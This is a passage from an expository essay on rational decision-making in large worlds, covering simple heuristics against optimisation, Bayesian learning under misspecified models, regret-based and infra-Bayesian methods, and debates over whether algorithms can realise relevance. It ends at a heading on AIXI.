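Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore ask in which environments a given rule succeeds or fails. A rule is *ecologically rational* to the extent that it suits the environment in which someone uses it. Their best-known example is a baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball. If he watches the ball and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, he will end up where the ball comes down without estimating its distance, spin or the wind. A beginner can follow this rule, unlike the equations for Friedman's billiard player, but it works only if the ball is already high in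 the air.

### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules with a standard result from statistics. If someone learns from a sample and then makes predictions, the average squared error has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is how far the average prediction, across all the samples the person might have seen, is from the truth. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

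In an invented example, a farmer buys a field that yields an average of 52 tonnes a year. She doesn't know this figure, but she knows that the county average is 50. The field's yield varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 6 tonnes, so the noise is 36 however she predicts the next harvest. If she averages n years of the field's own records, her bias is zero and her variance is 36/n. If she ignores the records and predicts 50, her variance is zero, but her prediction is 2 tonnes too low on average, so her squared bias is 4.

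| Years of records | Error from the field's records | Error from the county average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 |

If she has four years of records, she predicts better by ignoring them, even though they are free, accurate and about the right field. She should use them if she has more than nine years of records.

Flexible models have the same weakness as short records. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more flexible the curve, the better it matched the sample, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree 4) predicted new observations best. They then invented a place where the true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true pattern, because the more flexible curve also fitted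 the random variation in each sample.

### Deciding on one good reason

*Take-the-best* is a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It ranks yes-or-no cues by *validity*, the share of correct answers a cue gives when it favours one of the two. A cue that has been right three times and wrong once has a validity of 3/4. The person checks the most valid cue first, perhaps whether each city is a capital. If both are or neither is, she goes on to the next cue, perhaps whether each city has a football team in the top league. As soon as one city has a yes and the other a no, she picks the city with the yes and ignores the remaining cues.

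The usual alternative is *multiple regression*, which chooses the weight for each cue that best fits the known cases, then adds up all the weighted cues. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two in 1999 on 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, half of them from a textbook on regression. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They trained each method on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half.

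Regression fitted the known half better, but take-the-best predicted the new half more accurately on average. It looked up 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody expected it to do better.

How well a simple rule does against regression depends heavily on the amount of data, as one would expect from the table for the farmer. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love reused one of the 20 datasets, in which the task is to say which of two houses sold for more. It has 22 houses, which make 231 pairs, and 10 cues, such as living space and the number of fireplaces. Over 1,000 random splits, take-the-best did better than regression when both learned from 20 pairs, but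 regression did better when they learned from 100.

Take-the-best can also lose to a more laborious version of itself, which reranks the cues after each one to allow for overlap between them. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the cues don't overlap and each one outweighs all the weaker ones together. Mathematicians had proved that take-the-best has no bias there, but the laborious version still predicted better because its variance was lower. In another environment, where every cue was as closely tied to the answer as possible, take-the-best had the lower variance and predicted better. So knowing that a rule matches the structure of an environment isn't enough to know that it will predict well there.

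### Dividing money equally

Around the fourth century, Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. Modern finance starts with Harry Markowitz, who showed in 1952 how to choose the best mix of assets for an investor who cares only about the mean and variance of the return. This *mean-variance* method needs an expected return and a variance for every asset, and a covariance (a measure of how two assets move together) for every pair, which comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets.

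*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) compared 14 models of this kind with a rule that divides the money equally among the N assets. Several of the models were designed to cope with badly estimated inputs. The test used seven datasets of monthly returns, and each model chose its portfolio using only past returns. The paper compared the portfolios on three measures: the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation; the safe return that an investor would consider as good as the portfolio; and the amount of trading required.

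None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on any of the three measures. The model with the best Sharpe ratios minimised variance without using expected returns and did not allow *short selling* (selling borrowed assets). Its Sharpe ratio was not significantly better than that of equal division in any of the seven datasets.

DeMiguel and colleagues give an example with two assets that are really identical. Each has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so an investor should hold equal amounts. If she estimates the first asset's return at 9% by mistake, the mean-variance weights are in the proportion

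(0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08) : (0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.0108 : −0.0091.

Scaled to add up to 100%, her portfolio weights are 635% in the first asset and −535% in the second. With $10,000, she would sell short about $53,500 of the second asset to buy $63,500 of the first. Her true expected return is still 8%, but an error of one percentage point has raised the standard deviation from 20% to about 26%.

Using figures typical of the American stock market, they also worked out how much data the basic mean-variance method needs before it can be expected to beat equal division. It needs about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. In practice, investors use five or ten years of data.

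DeMiguel and colleagues wrote that they used equal division only as a benchmark and did not want to advocate it, though people often cite their study as an argument for it. They expect optimising to do better than equal division when the data cover a long period, when there are few assets, and when the truly best portfolio is much better than an equal one.

### Whether optimisation is to blame

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that critics blame the wrong part of the procedure. Markowitz's method finds the best portfolio for a given set of expectations but doesn't supply them. Studies that favour equal division usually take an asset's average return over a short recent period as its expected return. This can imply, for instance, that investors expect an asset to keep losing money, which would give them little reason to hold it. When Kritzman and colleagues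 used longer periods, or simple assumptions that seemed plausible, optimised portfolios beat equally weighted ones on later data.

According to Reasonable Deviations' *In Defense of Optimisation*, a reader's notes on the article, the study covered 13 datasets, some going back to 1926. It set expected returns in three ways: the same for every asset, an estimated reward for each asset's risk, or the average of all past returns. Optimised portfolios beat equal division with all three.

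This is a good objection to the view that the portfolio studies discredit optimisation as such. DeMiguel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should put more effort into estimating expected returns. But the optimisers' remedy, which is to give every asset the same expected return, discards all the evidence in the data about which assets did well. Both sides therefore ignore information, and they disagree about how much to ignore. Kritzman and colleagues restated their case in 2025, saying that equal division implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. That is too strong, because the farmer's four years of records were worth something and she still predicted better without them.

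Later results are mixed. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original test with data up to 2023. More models beat equal division than before, but none did so in every dataset. With ten years of data at a time, the basic mean-variance method had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in one dataset of 24 portfolios (0.42 against 0.19) and a lower one in a dataset of American industries (0.06 against 0.22). Letting the models use all the earlier data did not produce a consistent winner either.

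These differences may depend on the task. *Horses for Courses*, a study of American data, found that mean-variance methods did better at dividing money between broad asset classes, where estimation errors do less damage, while equal division did better at picking stocks within a class. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) shows that an investor with even modest forecasting ability gains substantially from optimising. To use this result, an investor has to know whether she has that ability.

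### Simple rules as extreme certainty

Parpart and colleagues make a deeper objection, that ignoring information is rarely if ever the best option. Their argument starts from *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights toward zero, which has the same effect as starting with a prior belief that they are small. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the person already knows the direction of each cue's effect, for instance that being higher in the league never makes a football team less likely to win.

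As this prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink toward zero, but their ratios approach one. The shrinking doesn't affect a choice between two teams, which depends only on the sign of the total. In the limit, the data have no influence and every cue counts equally, so the rule becomes *tallying*, which picks the team with more cues in its favour. Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best in a similar way, from a prior that increasingly rules out overlap between cues. This derivation also requires a separate rule that decides by the cue with the strongest output.

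A range of models with priors of moderate strength lies between ordinary regression and each simple rule. Parpart and colleagues tested these models on the same 20 datasets, and an intermediate model predicted best every time, whether the models were trained on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. So simple rules beat regression because regression gives the data too much weight, and a model that gives the data moderate weight beats both.

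The farmer can do the same. Suppose she knows that fields typically differ from the county average by about 2 tonnes. If yields and field averages both follow normal distributions, she can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much weight to give each estimate. With four years of records, the weights are 31% for her records and 69% for the county average. The error of this blend is 2.8, compared with 9 for the records alone and 4 for the county average. With nine years of records it is 2, and with 36 years it is 0.8. The blend has a smaller error than either estimate alone in every row of the table.

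This removes the apparent conflict with Good's theorem, which concerns someone who combines new information properly with what she already believes. But it also depends on her beliefs being accurate. If the farmer's field is 10 tonnes better than the average, the same blend has an error of about 49 after four years, while the records alone still have an error of 9. Parpart and colleagues say that a Bayesian model strikes the perfect balance provided it is correctly specified, but nobody can guarantee that in a large world.

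Parpart and colleagues' own test leaves the agent with a similar problem. They measured how well each strength of prior predicted the held-out pairs, and the middle of the range predicted best, but an agent has to choose the strength before seeing the results. It can estimate the best strength by setting aside some of its data. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) points out that doing this for similar settings in portfolio models takes time and "adds an extra layer of estimation risk". In the simulations of tallying, Parpart and colleagues also took the direction of each cue from the full dataset, including the pairs the models had to predict, so an agent would need to know the directions in advance.

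They leave open whether people use simple rules because the intermediate models are too hard to compute, or use something like the intermediate models and only appear to follow simple rules. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) suggests that the two descriptions can be combined. Participants watched the parts of a device switch on and off and judged which caused which. One model did approximate Bayesian inference using only simple counts of these events, and it matched the participants' judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier simple rules did. People may therefore ignore most of the evidence and still reason in a roughly Bayesian way about the rest.

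### Knowing which rule to use

A seller who satisfices needs a sensible aspiration level, and an investor needs to know whether her situation favours equal division. If a rule is only as good as its fit with the environment, an agent that can't describe its environment seems unable to choose one. Adding a rule for choosing rules restarts the regress of deciding how to decide.

Gorazda (2021), in *Can we remain rational in the large world?*, makes this objection. He thinks that ecological rationality explains people's behaviour better than the classical theory does, but that it probably predicts behaviour poorly and no longer provides guidance on what to do. Outside small worlds, where the rules of the environment may be random, incomplete or wrongly described, he sees repeated trial and error as the only reasonable method. If that succeeds, it may turn the large world into a small one.

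One reply is that the agent doesn't have to choose. *The roots of rationality* accepts that no method is best in every environment. It lists processes that fit methods to environments over very different periods, from a person's thinking and learning to market selection of firms and the evolution of cultures and genes. An outfielder can use the gaze rule without knowing why it works. These processes explain how an agent might come to have good rules, though Rich and colleagues raise doubts about how hard evolution's search is. They are less help to someone facing a new problem, who can't tell whether her inherited rule suits it.

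A more useful reply draws on recent writing on ecological rationality, which treats uncertainty as depending on both the agent and the environment, as Simon did with complexity. A firefighter entering a burning building is uncertain partly because she doesn't know the floor plan and partly because the fire itself is unpredictable. Experienced firefighters usually think of one plausible plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it unless they see a problem. They can do this because they have seen many fires and can recognise a type of situation without listing everything that could happen.

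On this view, an agent who can't describe the world can still learn something about her own position. An investor with 25 assets and ten years of returns can count the 350 numbers she has to estimate and see that 120 months are too few, even if she knows nothing about the next crash. The farmer can see that four harvests are not many. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) still list the difficulties of combining ecological rationality with economics as open problems for the program, but its advice in cases like these is definite. An agent with little data for each number should estimate fewer numbers.

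This improves on Savage's theory, because the agent needs much less knowledge and can check some of it, but it does not escape the dilemma entirely. The tests that support take-the-best and equal division used past data, so they support using these rules in the future only if the future resembles the past in the relevant ways. For example, an investor whose records contain no crash can't learn from them how a rule performs during a crash.

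Someone also has to decide what to apply the rules to. An investor who divides her money equally between a share fund and a bond fund has half of it in shares. If her bank adds three more share funds to the ones it offers, and she divides her money equally among all five, she has four fifths of it in shares, although nothing about the market has changed. The rule of equal division includes no way to choose the list of funds, just as Savage had no criterion for choosing a small world.

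## Learning when the true world is not among the hypotheses

Savage left the choice of a small world to judgement and experience. A poor choice would do little harm if later experience corrected it. Similarly, Bayesians often claim that enough evidence will bring people to the truth even if they start with very different opinions. Mathematicians have proved theorems that support this claim, but they assume that the truth is already among the possibilities each person considers.

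### What the convergence theorems require

A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of possible environments to which it gives some probability. The theorems require a *grain of truth*, meaning that the true environment is in this class. If the class is infinite, such as every possible chance that a coin lands heads, the learner usually only needs to give some probability to every range around the true value, however narrow. The hypotheses must also make different predictions about something the learner observes.

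Even a very small prior probability on the true hypothesis can be enough for learning. Suppose Nora keeps tossing a fair coin. She gives a one-in-a-million probability to its being fair, and splits the rest equally between a chance of heads of 0.2 and a chance of 0.7. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, she still favours 0.7 over a fair coin by about 80 to 1. After 200 tosses, again half of them heads, she favours a fair coin over 0.7 by about 75 to 1.

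This works because Nora's probability for any series of tosses is a weighted average of the probabilities her hypotheses give it. If the true hypothesis has weight w, her probability is at least w times the true one. The ratio of the true probability to hers can therefore never exceed 1/w, here a million, however long she goes on. If her predictions stayed worse than those of the true hypothesis, the ratio would eventually exceed that limit, so her predictions have to improve.

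If w is zero, there is no limit and the argument fails. This is usually the case outside toy problems. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that no hypothesis class a machine can handle is likely to contain a complete description of the real world.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

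Suppose Nora considers only 0.2 and 0.7, and starts by thinking them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. One head and one tail together multiply them by 3.5 × 0.375 = 1.3125. After 50 of each, the odds are 1.3125⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 0.7.

In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) studied what happens to a Bayesian learner's beliefs when none of its hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, the learner's belief ends up within a set of hypotheses that Berk called the *asymptotic carrier*. This set depends on the model, on which hypotheses the prior allows, and on the true distribution of the observations.

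They are the hypotheses closest to the truth, on a measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p, the divergence of a hypothesis q is

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the average amount per toss by which the log-probability under q falls below that under the truth. For the fair coin, it is about 0.223 for the hypothesis 0.2 and 0.087 for 0.7. The difference is 0.136 per toss, or 13.6 over 100 tosses, and e^13.6 is again about 800,000. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that belief also concentrates near the closest hypotheses when the class of hypotheses is much larger, and gives conditions that determine how fast.

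Nora's confidence is no sign that she is right, because the odds compare 0.7 only with 0.2. A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads would give 50 or fewer heads in only about one in 45,000 runs of 100 tosses, so 0.7 fits her results very badly. But 0.2 fits them far worse. Since the probabilities she gives the two hypotheses must add up to one, any probability that 0.2 loses goes to 0.7, and more tosses will only make her more confident in 0.7.

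A statistician who noticed the figure of one in 45,000 would suspect the model. Nora cannot use Bayes' rule to act on such a suspicion, because the rule only moves probability between hypotheses she already has. She would have to think of a new hypothesis, as the cook does after cracking a hard-boiled egg.

Learning can even make her decisions worse. Suppose someone offers her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the next toss is heads. Before any tosses, she gives heads a probability of 0.45, so she correctly refuses. After 100 tosses she thinks the ticket is worth 70 cents and buys it, but she loses 10 cents on average because the true chance of heads is 0.5. Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility does not rule out this loss, because expected utility in the theorem is calculated from her own probabilities.

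### Beliefs that never settle

Berk also gave an example in which belief does not converge. A simple case is a fair coin and the hypotheses that its chance of heads is 0.3 or 0.7, which are equally close to the truth. The odds in favour of 0.7 are (7/3) to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of ten for either side is ordinary after 100 tosses, and it gives odds of almost 5,000 to 1. The lead will keep reversing forever. Nora will therefore spend most of her time almost certain of one false hypothesis or the other.

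A learner's beliefs often settle down. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gives conditions under which beliefs converge on a single point whether or not the model is true, and finds that they do so for a large family of standard models under mild assumptions. So when a learner's beliefs stop changing, that doesn't show they are correct.

A learner who acts on her beliefs faces another difficulty, because her acts affect what she sees. Suppose a seller thinks demand is either strong or weak, and always charges the price that looks better at the moment:

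| | Chance of a sale at $5 | Chance of a sale at $8 | Better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | 80% | 60% | $8 |
| Weak demand | 60% | 20% | $5 |
| Real demand | 75% | 30% | $5 |

At $8, only 30% of customers buy, which fits weak demand better, so the seller cuts the price. At $5, 75% buy, which fits strong demand better, so she raises it again. She never settles on a price, although $5 is always better. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study such learners in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that their actions sometimes fail to converge.

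One can respond to all these examples by enlarging the class of hypotheses, but the larger class may still leave out the truth. If Nora considered every chance of heads between 0 and 1, she would soon find out that the coin is fair. But if a machine then made the coin alternate between heads and tails forever, she would become certain that the chance is 0.5 and never notice the pattern, because all her hypotheses assume that the tosses are independent. She could add hypotheses about patterns, but only for the patterns she thinks of.

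### What Huttegger's rules justify

*Large Worlds* (2017), a chapter of Simon Huttegger's book *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, begins with an example from Richard Price, the friend of Bayes who published his essay. A person just brought into the world sees the sun, loses sight of it on the first night, and has no idea whether it will return. Besides lacking probabilities, he may not know the basic constituents of his environment. Huttegger calls a world small if the learner fully knows the structure of the situation, and large if some relevant aspects are unknown or unforeseen.

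Huttegger (2017) argues in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds* that Bayesian solutions still exist here in an important sense. A learner can apply Bayesian methods to whatever information is available, and Huttegger works this out for two learning rules.

For example, a naturalist who has caught n beetles might give a species she has seen k times a probability of k/(n + 1) of being next, and give a new species 1/(n + 1). If she has caught six beetles of a brown species and three of a green one, the probabilities are 60% for brown, 30% for green and 10% for something new. She doesn't need to know in advance which species exist. Rules of roughly this form can be derived by assuming that the order of the catches makes no difference and that the probability of a known species depends only on how often she has seen it and on the total number of beetles caught.

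But suppose all the brown beetles came in April and all the green ones in June. Then the order does matter, and her rule will predict badly in July. The derivation shows that the rule is reasonable if she treats the order as irrelevant, but not that she should treat it that way. Huttegger accepts the general point that analysing a rule within the available information is not enough to establish that it is rational in a larger context. He discusses the problem in light of bounded rationality and Richard Jeffrey's *radical probabilism*, according to which a person's opinions need not rest on anything certain.

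This result is modest and partly negative, but it lets a learner separate the assumptions her rule depends on from those she can do without. The naturalist, for instance, can check the dates in her notebook.

A learner could also rely less on Bayesian reasoning over time. *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2011) models an agent that divides its credence between Bayesian reasoning, reasoning from past cases, and general rules. It gives conditions under which an agent that does not know the structure of the process behind its data will shift credence away from Bayesian reasoning. It also shows that purely random data can make some theories look plausible, so the reasoning the agent shifts to may be no more accurate.

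### Guarantees that need no true hypothesis

Computer scientists have developed methods with guarantees that hold whether or not any hypothesis is true. The best known, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the late 1980s and others refined, relies on a panel of N "experts". An expert can be a hypothesis, a rule of thumb or a person, as long as it recommends something in every round. Following an expert's advice costs between 0 and 1 each time. The learner does the following:

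1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follow its advice.
3. Find out what each expert's advice would have cost, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × cost), where η is a small positive number.

The learner's *regret* is its total cost minus that of the best single expert over the same rounds. If there are T rounds and η is √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most

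√((T/2) × ln N).

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 152, or 0.015 per round. When an expert's advice incurs the maximum loss of 1 in a round, its weight falls by about 6%.

The proof compares two limits on the total weight at the end. The total is at least the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that expert's total cost. It is also at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's expected total cost, because whenever the learner expects to pay a lot, the experts with most of the weight are paying a lot and losing weight. Combining the two gives

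L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and the chosen η makes the two terms equal, at about 76 each. The proof makes no assumption about where the costs come from. They may follow no pattern at all, or an opponent may choose them, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random draws.

| Experts | Rounds | Regret at most | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 152 | 0.015 |
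| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,517 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 263 | 0.026 |

The last row shows that adding experts barely weakens the guarantee, although keeping track of a million of them takes a lot of computing.

Suppose Nora can buy the 60-cent ticket before each of 1,000 tosses. One expert, who believes the 0.7 hypothesis, always buys, and another, who believes the 0.2 hypothesis, never does. Always buying loses about $100 on average, and never buying breaks even. If Nora is a Bayesian, she soon sides with the buyer, whose hypothesis fits the tosses better, and loses nearly $100. If she instead weights the experts by how much money their advice makes, her expected loss is at most about $19.

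Bayes' rule also has a guarantee, but for a different kind of loss. If Nora's loss on each toss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome, her total loss over any series of tosses is at most ln 2 more than that of the better hypothesis. So she predicts almost as well as someone who believed in 0.7 from the start, though that belief is a bad guide to buying tickets at 60 cents.

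### When acts change what follows

Low regret means only that the learner does almost as well as the best expert, which is little use if all 100 are bad. The learner also has to see the loss that every expert's advice would have produced. If it sees only the loss from its own action, a standard version of the method guarantees a regret of at most √(2TN ln N). For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,035, twenty times the bound when it sees every expert's loss.

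A more serious limit is that regret takes the course of events as fixed. Suppose two neighbouring shopkeepers decide each week whether to send customers to each other. Each earns $3 if both do and $1 if neither does. If only one does, she earns nothing and the other earns $5. One shopkeeper starts by sending customers, then copies what her neighbour did the week before.

Over 100 weeks, the neighbour would earn $300 by always sending customers and only $104 by never sending any. Yet if she never sends any, she has no regret, because given what the first shopkeeper actually did, sending customers would have earned her $3 in the first week and nothing afterwards. A learner that weights these two policies by the usual method will gradually favour the worse one, because each week's comparison leaves out how the learner's behaviour affects the following week.

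Irreversible damage is an even worse problem for the guarantee, which assumes that the loss in any single round is at most 1. If a disaster is as bad as 1,000 ordinary losses, the bound for 10,000 rounds rises from 152 to 152,000, which is too large to be useful. No method avoids this problem completely. Someone who must cross one of two bridges, with no evidence about which one will collapse, can't learn by trying both. Whatever rule she uses to choose, there is a possible world in which she dies with probability at least one half.

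The method therefore suits decisions that people repeat often and that have small stakes and little influence on what comes next, such as buying tickets on coin tosses. It is less suited to choosing a career or building a dam.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In *infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop around 2020, an agent still learns which hypotheses are true, but a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and the agent values an act by its worst result in the set, as in the economists' maxmin rule. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses and revise those probabilities.

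In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. For a single event such as heads, this is an interval, as *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains. Suppose Nora's hypotheses are that the chance of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.3, or between 0.4 and 0.8. A fair coin fits the second, though neither hypothesis gives its exact chance. Once she learns that the second is right, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth at least 40 cents to her, so she buys it at 30 cents but refuses it at 60.

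A hypothesis can leave much more than this unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes hypotheses that recommend one action in each state and predict only that a certain average will reach a certain level if the agent takes it. They don't predict the results of other actions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares such models with earlier work in which a hypothesis may output "don't know".

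Worst-case reasoning can make people abandon their own plans. With the urn of 10 red balls and 20 black or white ones, someone who follows the maxmin rule prefers a bet on "black or white" (worth 2/3) to one on "red or white" (worth 1/3 in the worst case). She then learns that the ball is not white. With ordinary updating, the worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, since there may be no black balls. She wants to switch to the bet she rejected, although both bets would have paid the same on white.

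The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping a record of what she would have won in the cases that the evidence rules out. Aryal and colleagues describe this record as an offset that the agent adds to the value of each remaining prospect. If there are b black balls, she would have won on white with probability (20 − b)/30. The two bets are then worth:

- Black: b/30 + (20 − b)/30 = 2/3, whatever b is
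- Red: 10/30 + (20 − b)/30 = (30 − b)/30, which is 1/3 at worst

So she keeps to her plan. When each hypothesis contains a single environment, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

The resulting guarantees compare the agent only with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* notes is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. They also still require a true hypothesis, although a partial description will do. Making a hypothesis vaguer makes it safer, but may lower its worst-case value. For example, the claim that the chance of heads lies between 0 and 1 is certainly true, but in the worst case it makes every ticket on heads worthless. Under this theory, one must choose how much to leave open instead of which exact environments to include.

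Aryal and colleagues have built what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in a small test with unknown probabilities. It also did well on a problem where the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's choice. It currently handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and carry no state from one decision to the next, so it offers little evidence about large worlds.

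### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis holds that agents will usually remain far smaller than their environments. If so, an agent can't store the best fixed solution, and it should keep adapting instead of looking for one.

This advice can be right even if the world never changes. Suppose a robot drives back and forth along a street with 500 white houses followed by 500 black ones. It can remember only one number, its probability that the next house is white. If it keeps the best fixed value, 0.5, it guesses right half the time. If it resets the number after each house to match the color it just saw, it makes one mistake per trip. A robot with enough memory for a map of the street would not need to adapt.

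Researchers have tried to turn this idea into a theory. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the problem as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information, and object that existing tests change the task in unnatural ways. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) treats the problem as constrained optimisation, much as Russell and Subramanian treated the design of programs. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, is the special case in which the agent has unlimited capacity.

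Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, avoid setting a limit on the agent by hand. They place it inside its environment, as a finite patch of a world that can simulate any computer. An example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. However large the patch is, the grid is larger. (An agent inside its environment also can't model all of it in detail, because it would have to model itself in full, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains.)

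They then propose a goal for the agent, which they call *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future, given the past).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its behaviour is simple, and one that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help to predict its future. Nobody can compute K in general, so in practice the paper compares the errors of two predictors, one that stops learning now and one that continues. The paper proves that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could.

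The goal in this proof rewards continued learning by definition, because an agent whose predictor has stopped learning scores zero. The proof therefore does not show that a machine with some other goal, such as sorting mail, has to keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn other things, but they do not prove it. In their experiment, where the agent observed only its own actions, a deep network of a common nonlinear type failed to keep its score up, while a linear one succeeded and improved as it got deeper.

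The claim that agents are smaller than the world is hard to dispute, but the evidence that they must keep adapting is mixed. Large language models show that a fixed solution can handle many tasks. Developers train them on a huge body of text and usually freeze them before release, yet they can do a wide variety of things nobody trained them for specifically. But these models also adapt to what they read during a task and look up information they lack, and developers replace them with versions trained on newer data. So the hypothesis looks right if "adapting" includes all this, and unproven if it means that the agent's internal settings must never stop changing.

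### Whether algorithms can make a large world small

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) think that adapting will not be enough. They argue that every algorithm operates in a small world by definition, because it works with symbols and rules that someone has fixed in advance. Organisms live in a large world and must first turn vague problems into definite ones. Jaeger and colleagues call this *relevance realization* and claim that all living things, including bacteria, do it, but that no algorithm can fully capture it.

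They argue that a rule of thumb can't solve the problem of picking out what is relevant, because it works only once someone has specified a goal, a set of actions and the relevant cues. In their view, nobody can list everything that might be relevant to a situation, and relevant things share no property that would identify them. A program that searches for the relevant features needs to know where to search, which raises the same problem again. They also argue that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive, while a machine's purposes come from outside. Jaeger (2023) concluded that genuine artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from the current algorithmic approach.

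Jaeger and colleagues connect their argument to the *frame problem*. The technical version is the problem of describing an action's effects in logic without listing everything that stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports that researchers have more or less solved it. The philosophical version is a separate problem about how a creature with many beliefs can update them sensibly.

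The regress argument proves too much, because it would also apply to bacteria. Evolution has built them to swim toward sugar without first working out where to look for relevant features. Russell and Subramanian's programs avoid the regress of deciding how to decide in the same way, by running without first justifying their own methods. If a built-in response can end the regress for an organism, it is unclear why it cannot do so for a program.

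The claim that algorithms live in small worlds also conflates the symbols a program uses with the problems it works on. A camera with a thousand black or white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different images. The designer fixes the pixels in advance but may not have imagined most of what they will show. A program can learn from these images to separate hard-boiled eggs from raw ones as they spin, even if nobody gave it those categories. Jaeger and colleagues reply that the framing is still there, only indirect. That is true, but an animal's eyes and nerves also limit what it can distinguish.

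Recent work casts some doubt on the practical side of their claim. *Realize What Matters* (2026) translates the theory of relevance realization, which one of Jaeger's co-authors helped to create, into computational principles for organising more information than a system could otherwise reason about. People can also now give an AI system an ill-defined problem, such as finding out why a shop's sales are falling. The system will choose which records to examine, propose explanations and drop the ones that don't explain the fall. It makes mistakes about what is relevant, but it works without rules written in advance for that shop.

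Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms can mimic relevance realization, so such examples don't refute their view. But allowing for mimicry also makes the view hard to test. It makes the view much less important for decision theory too, because a machine whose mimicry leads it to the right records chooses as well as someone who really understands what matters.

The remaining argument is about goals. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that participants in human practices decide together what matters and answer for their decisions, whereas in an AI system an engineer stipulates what is relevant and fixes it in an objective. This difference is real and bears on whether a machine can have interests of its own. But an accountant who investigates the shop also gets her task from its owner, and she can still work out which records are relevant.

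## Agents uncertain about mathematics and about themselves

One way to avoid missing a hypothesis is to consider more of them. At the extreme, an agent would consider every environment that a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described such an agent in 2000 and called it AIXI. AIXI is far more capable than any real agent, but its hypotheses still leave out every world that contains another agent like itself.

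### AIXI

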